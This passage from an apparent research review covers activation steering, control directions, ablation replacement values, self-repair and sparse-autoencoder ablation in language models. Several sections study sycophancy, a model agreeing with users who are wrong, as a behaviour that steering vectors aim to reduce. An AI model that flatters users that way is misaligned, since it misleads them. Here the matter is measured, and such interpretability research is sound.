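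*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) instead opens the gate based on how closely a prompt resembles the examples that produced the vector. Prompts close to those examples are steered at full strength, less similar ones are steered less, and those beyond the examples' range are not steered at all. This should help with unfamiliar prompts, but probably not when the prompts to steer and the prompts to leave alone look alike, as they did for bias.

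A gate can also act on individual numbers in an activation. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (September 2026) steered Gemma-3-4B and Qwen-3-1.7B away from toxic text and from single concepts such as "baby". Their method adds two gates for each number. One excludes numbers whose values barely differ between wanted and unwanted text. The other checks the number's current value at every token. For example, if a number averages 0 in ordinary text and 2 in toxic text, with the same spread in both, the method changes it only when it is above 1.

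In Gemma, 6.5 percent of unsteered continuations were toxic. At settings within a fixed limit on capability loss, CAST reduced this to 3.7 percent and DSAS to 3.5 percent. With the additional gates, the rates were 2.1 and 0.5 percent, respectively. The gates therefore seem to avoid some changes that reduced capability without reducing toxicity.

Fereidouni and colleagues measured capability only by MMLU and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Their MMLU score is the average probability of the correct option, which is more sensitive than accuracy but doesn't require the model to generate text. In Qwen, the methods had similar scores over most of the range. These results leave open whether the gates protect mathematical ability or prevent endless replies, since Raj found both problems among interventions that had stayed within a set limit on MMLU. A gate also doesn't guarantee a good overall balance.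 In Yang and colleagues' comparison, A-PSR, which varies its strength from token to token, had larger combined side effects than prompting.

### Training the model to tolerate steering

Instead of adapting the intervention to the model, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, adapted the model to the intervention. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat while adding steering vectors of random strength. The vectors came from sentences about topics such as crime or anger, contrasted with sentences about harmless topics such as tennis. On ordinary questions, the training penalised

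KL(Q‖P)

where Q is the prediction of the steered model and P that of the original model without steering. The reversed order gives more weight to new mistakes. Some training batches had no steering, so that the model would also keep its abilities when nobody steered it.

Stickland and colleagues found that, after such training, steering still worked on adversarial prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. They attribute this to how little those prompts resemble the ordinary questions used in training. The training had reduced the vector's effect mainly on ordinary questions, where steering wasn't needed.

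They then steered both models towards caution and had GPT-4 score their replies on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests covering tasks such as mathematics, coding and role-play.

| Steering multiplier | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 6.63 |
| −0.5 | 6.05 | 6.43 |
| −0.75 | 4.67 | 5.17 |

At −0.5, the loss fell from 0.48 points to 0.20. At −0.75, both models resisted the attacks equally well, so their scores can be used to compare side effects. The trained model scored half a point higher, but still 1.46 points below its own unsteered score. Stickland and colleagues consider a one-point drop roughly equivalent to halving the computation used to train the original model, so a large part of the damage remained.

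MT-Bench is not a fully independent check, because they used it to choose between two versions of the training. Their test with an anti-sycophancy vector is a better check, because that vector played no part in the training. Each question came with a right or wrong answer suggested by the user. At the same steering strength, the trained model followed the suggestion less often and answered more questions correctly than the original. The tolerance extended to at least one new vector and one new task. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a newer or larger model, or to have measured a wide range of untargeted behaviours as Siu and colleagues did.

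Stickland and colleagues also tried a gate, using Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, to decide which prompts to steer. With this gate, the original model did about as well as the trained model did without one. But the classifier labelled every MT-Bench request safe, so the model was never steered on that test and its score was that of the unsteered model. A classifier that needed less compute, which read the model's own activations, labelled only 80 percent of the requests safe. Training a model to tolerate steering could be useful for the other 20 percent, where the gate opens by mistake.

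This kind of training is suitable for controlling a model but causes a problem for explaining it, because a researcher who fine-tunes a model to withstand an intervention is no longer studying the original model. If the vector then changes one behaviour without affecting the others, the training may have created that separation.

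## How can a concept's effect be told apart from general disruption?

Suppose a user suggests the wrong answer to each of a set of two-choice questions, and the model picks the right one 20 percent of the time. A researcher adds a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, and the figure rises to 45 percent. The vector may have reduced sycophancy, but general disruption could also have caused the rise, because scrambling the model's choices would move the figure towards 50 percent. The model might also have started to contradict users whether or not they are right.

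Researchers use control directions to test whether an effect comes from general disruption rather than the concept. They repeat the intervention with vectors that don't represent the concept but resemble the real vector in some other respect, such as length. A control can rule out an alternative explanation only if that explanation predicts the same effect for the control as for the real vector.

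### Removing random directions

In an early study, *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased grammatical information from BERT's activations and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. They used INLP, which keeps removing directions until no linear classifier can predict the erased information better than by always guessing the most common class. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

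To erase grammatical relations such as subject and object, INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and accuracy fell from 94.1 to 7.1 percent. Removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy to 12.3 percent, so almost any removal of that size would have ruined the predictions, and the drop is weak evidence that BERT depends on these relations. The evidence was much better for broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Removing the 264 directions INLP found for them lowered accuracy to 61.9 percent, while removing 264 random ones left it at 89.7 percent.

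Elazar and colleagues also gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its later layers. Accuracy recovered to 97.3 percent for broad parts of speech but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, which suggests that erasing grammatical relations had removed other information too.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than INLP. They then tried mean projection, a more precise method that removes only one direction per class. Removing 41 directions for grammatical relations lowered accuracy to 79.5 percent, compared with 94.0 percent after removing 41 random directions. This result supports the claim that BERT uses information about grammatical relations, which their INLP results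 could not.

A comparison with random controls needs more than one random draw. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found so much variation between draws that a researcher could wrongly dismiss a feature because a single control happened to have a large effect.

### Random steering vectors of equal length

The usual control for steering is a random vector scaled to the same length as the steering vector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the two vectors are almost orthogonal, so the control shows the effect of adding a vector of that length in an unrelated direction.

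Steering in a random direction can also change a model's behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured score by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the tested strengths. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that some larger Qwen models drifted towards English when pushed in random directions. A vector meant to produce English therefore has to produce more of it than random directions do, not just more than the unsteered model does.

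Random vectors can also disrupt a model too little to be a fair baseline. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compared them with vectors that vary along the same directions as real activations, and found that random vectors of the same length changed the model's predictions less. This difference had affected earlier conclusions about sparse autoencoders, whose reconstruction errors seemed unusually damaging compared with random vectors but much less so compared with the more realistic ones.

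### Why equal length is not an equal dose

A model turns a score for each token, called a logit, into a probability. Suppose steering changes the logit of token w by δ(w). The new probability Q(w) is P(w)e^δ(w), divided by the sum of these products over all tokens. Substituting this into the definition of KL gives

KL(P‖Q) = ln[Σ P(w)e^δ(w)] − Σ P(w)δ(w)

For small changes, expanding the logarithm leaves

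KL(P‖Q) ≈ ½ Var(δ)

where the variance weights each token by its original probability. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, point out that raising every logit by the same amount therefore costs nothing.

If three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, raising only the first logit by 0.2 gives a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.0084 and a KL of about 0.0042 nats. Raising only the third logit by 0.2 gives a KL of about 0.0018 nats, and raising all three by 0.2 gives a KL of zero.

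Now let v be a vector of length one, added with strength c. For a small push, each δ(w) is proportional to c and linear in v, so the variance is quadratic in both:

KL ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

The matrix F is the Fisher information. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive it for an intermediate layer as

F = JᵀWᵀ[diag(p) − ppᵀ]WJ

Here J describes how a small change at that layer alters the final activation, W converts the final activation into logits, and p lists the original probabilities. If two vectors of equal length have vᵀFv values of 1 and 0.01, the first causes 100 times as much KL, and the second must be made ten times as long to match it.

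In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found that the values of vᵀFv along the matrix's principal directions spanned more than six orders of magnitude. A random vector spreads over all of these directions, including the many that hardly affect the output. Suppose, for simplicity, that 2 percent of the directions affect the output equally and the rest don't affect it at all. A random vector then causes, on average, a fiftieth of the KL caused by an equally long vector that lies entirely within those directions, and would have to be about seven times longer to match it. A steering vector can therefore beat equal-length controls simply because it disturbs the output more.

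KL matching removes this advantage. The researcher gives each vector whatever strength produces a fixed KL, κ, on neutral prompts. From the formula above, that strength is c = √(2κ / vᵀFv). If s is the behaviour score and ∇s its gradient, the change in the score is approximately

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (vᵀ∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

Since κ is the same for every vector, the comparison depends on how much each vector changes the behaviour for the same disturbance. The formula holds only for small pushes, so researchers measure the KL and search for the strength that brings it to κ. They match the KL only on the chosen prompts, not on other text.

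### Controls that share more with the real vector

Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a stricter control than a random direction is a random combination of the few directions with the most variation. This tests whether any vector in that subspace would have worked. For an SAE feature, the equivalent control is another feature from the same dictionary. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a feature that did better than random directions but worse than 14 of 20 other features from its dictionary.

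A researcher can also rebuild the steering vector from shuffled labels. They run contrastive activation addition with the same texts, layer and averaging, but choose at random which activation in each pair to subtract from the other. The labels then no longer indicate which text in a pair expresses the concept.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) stresses that these controls test different explanations. A random vector with the usual pattern of variation shows whether any typical direction would have changed the output, while a shuffled vector shows whether the fitting procedure would have produced the effect without meaningful labels. KL matching can be combined with either, because it sets a vector's strength, not its direction.

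### The SteerCheck experiment

Luo, Liang and Xuan (August 2026) tested an anti-sycophancy vector with all of these controls in *STEERCHECK*. They preregistered the thresholds and pass rules. They increased the number of controls after working out that their initial 100 per family could never reach the required significance level.

The main experiment used layer 28 of Qwen3-14B and 960 control vectors: 320 random ones, 320 random combinations of the eight directions with the most variation, and 320 rebuilt from shuffled labels. Luo and colleagues set every vector's strength to produce a KL divergence of 0.09 to 0.11 nats on neutral prompts, without looking at the behaviour scores.

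They measured behaviour as the difference between the logits of two answers, and the real vector raised this by an average of 4.23 over 128 questions. If k of the 320 controls in a family did at least as well, the p-value for that family is

p = (1 + k) / 321

The vector had to beat each family at the 1 percent level after a correction for testing three families.

| Control family | 95th percentile of control effects | Controls at least as strong | Corrected p | Result |
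|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | Pass |
| Main subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | Pass |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | Fail |

The failure was narrow. With two stronger shuffled vectors instead of four, the real vector would have passed.

The real vector also had to beat the controls on the questions where steering worked worst. Luo and colleagues compared the seventh-lowest of each vector's 128 individual effects, which was −1.50 for the real vector. The vector failed against all three families of controls, with corrected p-values of 0.79 to 0.97, and about 97 percent of the random vectors did at least as well. This test is hard for an effective vector to pass, because a weak control probably changes few answers much in either direction. Luo and colleagues hadn't established how large an effect the test could detect, so they treat the failure as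 a lack of proof and not as evidence against the vector.

The reversed real vector lowered the average score by 3.90. If disruption had caused the original gain regardless of direction, the reversed vector should have raised the score too. Half the difference between the two effects, 4.07, is the part of the original gain that reverses with the vector's sign, and only the remaining 0.17 does not.

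Yet the random vectors raised the score by an average of 1.12, about a quarter of the real vector's effect. A random vector and its opposite are equally likely, so effects that reverse when the vector's sign is flipped should cancel in this average, and the 1.12 probably comes from disruption. The real vector seems to cause much less disruption, so subtracting the controls' average effect would not give an exact estimate of the concept's contribution.

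### Alignment leakage

After the experiment, Luo and colleagues reconstructed the control vectors and measured their cosine similarity to the real vector. The similarity was above 0.5 for 25.3 percent of the shuffled vectors, 7.8 percent of the main-subspace vectors and none of the random vectors. The four shuffled vectors that beat the real one had similarities of 0.80 to 0.93, so they were nearly copies of it. Luo and colleagues call this alignment leakage.

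It may seem odd that shuffling leaves so much of the original direction. Suppose there are 100 pairs and each activation difference has length 1, with 0.6 along a shared direction and 0.8 along a direction of its own. In the real average, the shared parts add up to 0.6, while the others largely cancel and leave about 0.08. With random signs, the shared parts mostly cancel too, and leave about 0.06. The shuffled vector is only about a sixth as long as the real one, but its cosine with the shared direction is typically

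0.06 / √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.6

up to sign. When the researcher strengthens this short vector to match the real one, the remaining shared part grows with it.

The general result follows in the same way. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i, let u be the direction of the real average, and let n be the number of pairs. A shuffled vector is (1/n)Σεᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Its component along u has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the square root of the average square. Its total length is typically about rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. Dividing one by the other gives the approximate standard deviation of the cosine:

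A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

The √n cancels, so using more pairs doesn't generally reduce the leakage, which depends instead on how much of each individual difference lies along the average direction. For the Qwen vector, A was 0.606 and the measured standard deviation was 0.577. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, A correlated with the simulated standard deviation at 0.98. All 21 combinations came from two related series of Qwen models, so leakage may be smaller or larger in other models. Computing A requires only the stored activations.

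Leakage doesn't invalidate the shuffled-label test, because the test doesn't require the shuffled vectors to be orthogonal to the real one. It assumes that if the labels carried no relevant information, either orientation of each pair would be equally likely. The real vector would then be another draw from the shuffled family and would rarely rank near the top by chance.

Because of leakage, a concept vector can fail this comparison even when the concept has a real effect. If a direction controls sycophancy, a near-copy should reduce sycophancy about as well, and a large family of shuffled vectors will contain several near-copies. Losing to four shuffled vectors therefore shows only that this particular vector did not clearly outperform the whole family.

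The results for the 960 vectors also show that the effect did not require a precise direction. Controls with a cosine of about 0.3 with the real vector produced 73 percent of its effect, those near 0.5 produced 85 percent, and those near 0.9 produced 97 percent. These averages combine families that differ in other ways, and they come from one behaviour at one layer. But they are consistent with *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), which found that adding a random orthogonal direction to a steering vector barely changed its effect. Outperforming random vectors therefore does not show that a direction is the only one that works, or even the best.

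### Can any vector pass?

To check that their test could be passed, Luo and colleagues later tried two behaviours for which they expected clearer effects. One vector made the model continue English text in French, and the other made its text less toxic. They used 512 test items and 999 controls per family.

| Model | French | Less toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Pass | Fail |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Pass | Pass |

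The three passes include the test on the worst-affected items, so an effective steering vector can meet the full standard. But none of the three held up in a sensitivity check that relaxed the assumption that both orientations of a pair are equally likely. The check set a parameter, Γ, to 1.10, which usually means allowing odds of up to 1.1 to 1, or about 52 to 48 instead of 50 to 50. The check is deliberately pessimistic, but a small hidden imbalance in the pairs could be enough to overturn the passes.

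### Why the frontier study found a clearer result

Raj ran similar controls on the 109 interventions chosen under limits on benchmark losses, drawing 20 control vectors for each intervention and type of control. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, much more than the control vectors did.

| Control | Average gain | Interventions that beat the controls' 97.5th percentile |
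|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Random, equal off-target KL | 0.003 | 84% |
| Shuffled labels, equal length | 0.001 | 73% |

Raj compared the real vectors with the average control, whereas Luo and colleagues compared theirs with the strongest controls. Raj's control averages are close to zero partly because shuffled vectors point towards the real vector as often as away from it, so their effects cancel. Near-copies of the real vector are most common among the strongest controls.

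The last column of the table is closer to their test, and there too the shuffled labels were the hardest control to beat. In Llama 3.1, only 53 percent of the real vectors beat them. With 20 draws, beating the 97.5th percentile is nearly the same as beating every control. In SteerCheck, 4 of 320 shuffled vectors beat the real one, so a random set of 20 would contain none of those 4 about 78 percent of the time. So the vector that failed SteerCheck would usually have passed Raj's comparison, at a rate close to the 73 percent that Raj found.

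With twenty controls, the p-value can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048, and Raj doesn't present the percentile as a formal significance test. The frontier study is good evidence that learned directions work better than typical disruption across seven behaviours and four models. SteerCheck covers fewer cases but tests each one to a much higher standard.

### Effects shared with a neighbouring concept

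Better random controls can't rule out every rival explanation. In Luo and colleagues' sycophancy data, the wanted answer always began with "No" and the unwanted one with "Yes", so the real vector could partly encode saying "No". A random vector wouldn't share that tendency, and shuffling would usually weaken it, so a larger effect than either control's wouldn't rule out this explanation.

Luo and colleagues tested whether a steering vector made models contradict users in general, not only when the users were wrong. They used 64 facts, each presented once by a user who had it wrong and once by a user who had it right. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored each model in two ways, which gave four comparisons. Steering raised the score for correcting the mistaken user in all four. In three, it also lowered the score for agreeing with the user who was right, as one would expect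 if the vector had this general effect.

The results differed for free-written replies, where human raters found that steering made DeepSeek correct mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, without a clear loss when the user was right. Qwen improved by only 2 points, which could be due to chance.

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, propose a more direct control, which is a vector built in the same way for a competing concept. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. A judge model scored every reply from 0 to 1 on its use of each framework. Specificity is the average advantage that each vector has on its own framework:

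½[(K from Kantian vector − K from utilitarian vector) + (U from utilitarian vector − U from Kantian vector)]

K and U are the scores for the two frameworks. Suppose both scores are 0.3 without steering, and steering with either vector raises both to 0.5. Each vector increases the use of the framework it is named after, and could do so more than any number of random vectors, but its specificity is zero because it raises the other framework's score by the same amount.

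Xu and Sun found nearly this pattern in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. At the highest strength in the main experiment, the two vectors' scores on each framework differed by at most a few hundredths of a point. Between a twentieth and a third of the vector pairs produced exactly the same reply, so the result doesn't depend only on the judge. Three of the interventions had beaten random vectors and met the other requirements of a usefulness test on development examples, but their specificity was still close to zero.

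When Xu and Sun named a framework in the prompt, its score rose and the other fell, so the models could distinguish the two. The vectors did not separate the scores because each was built by contrasting a request to apply one framework with a neutral request, and so both mostly captured the request to apply some ethical framework. The part that distinguished them made up only 5 to 8 percent of their squared length. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built by the same method, shared less and did move the two scores apart.

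## What should replace a component that is ablated?

An ablation always replaces the component's output with some other value. That value can itself disrupt the model, which makes the component look more important than it is. Compensation by later layers makes the component look less important than it is.

### Four replacement values

Let A(x) be the component's ordinary output on input x, M(x) the model's ordinary prediction, and M(x, a) its prediction when the researcher sets the component's output to a. The importance score is

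Δ = E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

where E is the average over inputs and L measures how far the two predictions differ, for instance by KL divergence. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare several choices of a, including these four:

| Method | Replacement value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a = 0 | What if the component added nothing at all? |
| Mean | a = E[A(X)] | What if it gave its average output on every input? |
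| Resample | a = A(X′), where X′ is a random other input | What if it responded to an unrelated input? |
| Optimal | a* = the constant that minimises Δ | How well could the model do if the component carried no information about the input? |

Suppose a component outputs 5 plus a signal of +1 or −1, each half the time. The later layers subtract 5 and output the result, so the model ordinarily predicts the signal exactly. Let L be the squared difference between the model's predictions with and without the ablation.

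| Method | Score when signal is +1 | Score when signal is −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 36 | 16 | 26 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 0 or 4 | 0 or 4 | 2 |
| Optimal | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the replacement is a constant a, the average is (a − 5)² + 1. The 1 comes from losing the signal. Zero ablation adds 25 because it also removes the constant that the later layers depend on. Resampling keeps the constant but inserts the wrong signal half the time, which raises the average more than having no signal does.

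The mean is optimal here only because the later layers are linear. The component never outputs 5 on an ordinary input, so training doesn't directly constrain what the later layers do with that value. If they turned 5 into a prediction of 3, mean ablation would score 10. Resampling would still score 2. The optimal score would still be 1, provided some value between 4 and 5 gives a prediction of 0. The component never produces that value either, so an optimal constant can also be off-distribution.

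Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They take two prompts that differ only in the property of interest, on which the component outputs a₁ and a₂. If m is the midpoint of the two outputs, then writing in the value v on the first prompt gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a₂ − a₁)

A dose of 1 is the original signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the opposite signal. In the example, mean ablation gives a dose of 0 and resampling gives 1 or −1. Zero ablation gives a dose of −5 when the signal is +1 and 5 when it is −1, so in both cases the later layers receive what looks like a strong negative signal.

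Ahmad and colleagues found that, in real models, mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average but not for every pair of prompts. When a component's activations barely differ between the two prompts, even a small distance between the mean and their midpoint produces a large dose.

### How much of the measured importance is collateral?

Li and Janson divide the damage from ablation into deletion, the loss of information about the input, and spoofing, the insertion of misleading or inconsistent information. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete all the information the component carried about the input, so any damage beyond what optimal ablation causes must come from spoofing.

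They measured this in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification (IOI), where the model should continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The components were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. For the median component, the optimal score was 11.1 percent of the zero-ablation score, 33.0 percent of the mean-ablation score and 17.7 percent of the resampling score. Between two thirds and nine tenths of the apparent importance therefore came from the replacement value. These shares are minimums, because even the best constant may slightly distort the computation in later layers.

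The choice of replacement value also changed the ranking of components. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which patches in activations from a matching prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.590 for zero ablation. Matched prompts are a good source of replacement values where they exist, but they are hard to write for less structured tasks.

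Optimal ablation needs no matched prompts, but the researcher has to train the constants. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts each constant at the mean and adjusts it for up to 1,000 steps.

Training the replacement constants becomes a concern when a researcher tests a circuit, a small set of components and connections that supposedly performs a task, by ablating everything else. Li and Janson found IOI circuits with 1,000 connections whose loss under optimal ablation was 88 percent lower than the best they could find under resampling. Part of a circuit's success may come from the constants, which can't carry information about which name is correct in a given prompt but can supply what all the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word is a name.

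### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argues for resampling on different grounds. When researchers say that a component doesn't matter for a task, they usually mean that its output carries no relevant information about the particular input, not that the output could be anything. Resampling tests for such information directly, because the component keeps its usual range of outputs and loses only their connection to the input.

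Causal scrubbing extends the idea to a hypothesis about a whole computation. Suppose a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, D outputs whether either check succeeded, and C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the researcher may replace A's output with its output on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both. C's output may come from any input. The procedure works backwards from the network's answer and makes every swap the hypothesis allows. If average performance falls, the hypothesis omits something that matters.

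One hypothesis is that the component that outputs 5 plus a signal conveys only the signal's sign. This hypothesis allows swaps between inputs with the same sign, and the score is 0. The hypothesis that the component conveys nothing relevant allows swaps between any inputs, and the score is 2.

Resampling replaces a component's output with another output the model produces, which keeps it closer to normal than an arbitrary constant. The combination may still be unusual, because the outputs of different components now come from different inputs. Li and Janson count such contradictions as a form of spoofing. Resampling therefore suits a strict test of whether a component is irrelevant, while the optimal ablation score is a better estimate of how much the component's information contributes.

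The choice of replacement value matters most when the researcher replaces most of the model. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components it had identified as responsible for a prediction and replaced all the others. The prediction survived in 33 percent of cases when the replacement values were zeros and in 3 percent when they were resampled. When the paper replaced only the identified components instead, the choice of value changed the result by just seven points. Tests of whether a circuit is sufficient therefore depend more on the replacement value than tests of whether it is necessary, perhaps because they insert far more misleading values.

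### Self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compares two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers respond. In a 7-billion-parameter model answering factual questions, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also break later steps.

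Later layers partly compensated for the ablation of an attention layer in two ways. A later attention layer often contributed more to the leading token's logit, and late MLP blocks, which ordinarily lower that logit, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, could not have caused them, because this model was trained without it.

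Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same phenomenon for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so researchers can't correct for it with a fixed percentage.

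Some self-repair requires no response from any component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final activation by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the activation, so S falls to S′ and all the remaining contributions grow:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so the self-repair is 0.19. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 percent of self-repair to this rescaling, a figure they treat as rough.

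Rescaling also depends on the replacement value. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, replacing its output with zeros always shortened the final activation, while resampling shortened it in 91 percent of cases. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the scaling factor S fixed.

### Dormant backups and standing counterweights

An ablation can measure a component's effect correctly even when other components compensate. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the first removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3, which is the first component's correct net effect in the intact model. If instead a backup component adds 0.7 only after the ablation, the first component's effect in the intact model was the full 1, and the measured drop of 0.3 understates it.

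Indirect object identification (IOI) seems to involve dormant backup heads. Three heads in GPT-2 Small copy the correct name to the output, but Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three changes the logit difference between the two names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Eight known backup heads compensate for most of the loss.

To find such backups, Gong and colleagues ablate each head outside the main three twice, once in the intact model and once with the main three already ablated, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the backups, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When they replaced the main three with other sets of three heads whose ablation did similar damage, the score was only 0.40, so general disruption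 doesn't explain the growth. The method requires the researcher to know the main heads beforehand.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is the release of opposition already present in the intact model. They studied true-or-false judgments in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, where one or two neurons carried about half of the effect. They varied the dose λ of these neurons' signal and measured the contribution of each later unit, which roughly followed a straight line:

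contribution = b + γλ

Of 81 later units, 52 had a reliably negative slope γ, which makes them counterweights, and 16 had a reliably positive slope. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation at held-out doses, depending on the model. A unit that stayed off until the signal fell below some threshold would not follow such a line.

A straight line could still come from a dormant backup. For example, a unit with b = 0.3 and γ = −0.3 contributes nothing in the intact model (λ = 1) and 0.3 once the signal is gone (λ = 0). To show that a unit was opposing the signal, the researcher therefore has to measure its contribution before the ablation as well as the slope. Ahmad and colleagues did find units that opposed the correct answer in the intact models, but they had selected units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion of counterweights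 may be different elsewhere.

Layers often oppose each other in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, and reverses more when the previous layer adds more. GPT-2 shows self-repair but not this pattern, so the pattern can't fully explain self-repair.

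### Does self-repair grow with model size?

The most direct comparison across sizes suggests that it shrinks. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, zero-ablated heads that retrieve the correct name on IOI in six Pythia models. They split the outcome exactly:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution that the ablation removes, and H is the loss that remains at the output. R is the effect of weaker suppression by heads that normally suppress the answer, B is the net response of all other components, and N is the effect of rescaling.

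At D = 0.5 logits, compensation in the 410-million-parameter model came to about 0.55 logits, so the ablation slightly improved the output. In the 12-billion-parameter model, compensation was only about 0.12 logits, which left a loss of 0.38 logits. The smaller model had more suppression to release, about 1.1 logits compared with 0.2 in the larger one.

Replacing a head's output with zeros may change it more in some models than in others, which could distort the comparison. But the pattern also appeared when Gupta and colleagues damaged the heads by storing their weights at lower precision. McGrath and colleagues found their 70 percent by ablating whole layers on another task, so the two results don't conflict. Small models may still be a poor guide to how much an ablation understates a component's effect in large ones.

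### How stable are the resulting circuits?

A finding can hold across replacement values and still depend on other choices. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. Zero-ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than zero-ablating other tasks' circuits when the circuits were found with one discovery method, and by 5.4 points more with a second method. Mean ablation led to the same conclusion, that circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are barely specific to their task.

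However, the two discovery methods found different circuits for the same task, and these shared 23 percent of their combined components. By comparison, the circuits that the first method found for two different tasks shared 56 percent.

Even one method can give different circuits on different runs. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the copied words were and repeating each extraction three times. The circuits had different connections but worked about equally well on one another's inputs. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

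Redundancy is a likely reason. If either of two connections can do a job, removing one has little effect, so a search that discards connections with small effects may drop either. A component's absence from a circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

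## What else changes when a sparse-autoencoder feature is ablated?

Unlike an attention head, which is part of the model, an SAE feature belongs to a second network that only approximates the model's activations. Ablating a feature can therefore cause collateral changes, because the approximation may leave out part of the activations or the feature may carry information that its label doesn't cover.

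### The reconstruction error

An SAE's reconstruction, ĥ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, rarely matches the activation exactly. The remainder is the error ε, so h = ĥ + ε. A researcher who ablates feature i can run the model on the altered reconstruction,

h′ = ĥ − aᵢdᵢ

or add the error back, which leaves everything except the feature as it was:

h′ = ĥ − aᵢdᵢ + ε = h − aᵢdᵢ

Suppose h = (4, 3, 1), and the SAE represents it as 4 × (1, 0, 0) plus 3 × (0, 1, 0). The reconstruction is (4, 3, 0) and the error is (0, 0, 1). Ablating the second feature and keeping the error gives (4, 0, 1). Dropping the error gives (4, 0, 0), which also changes the third number, even though the feature's third component is zero.

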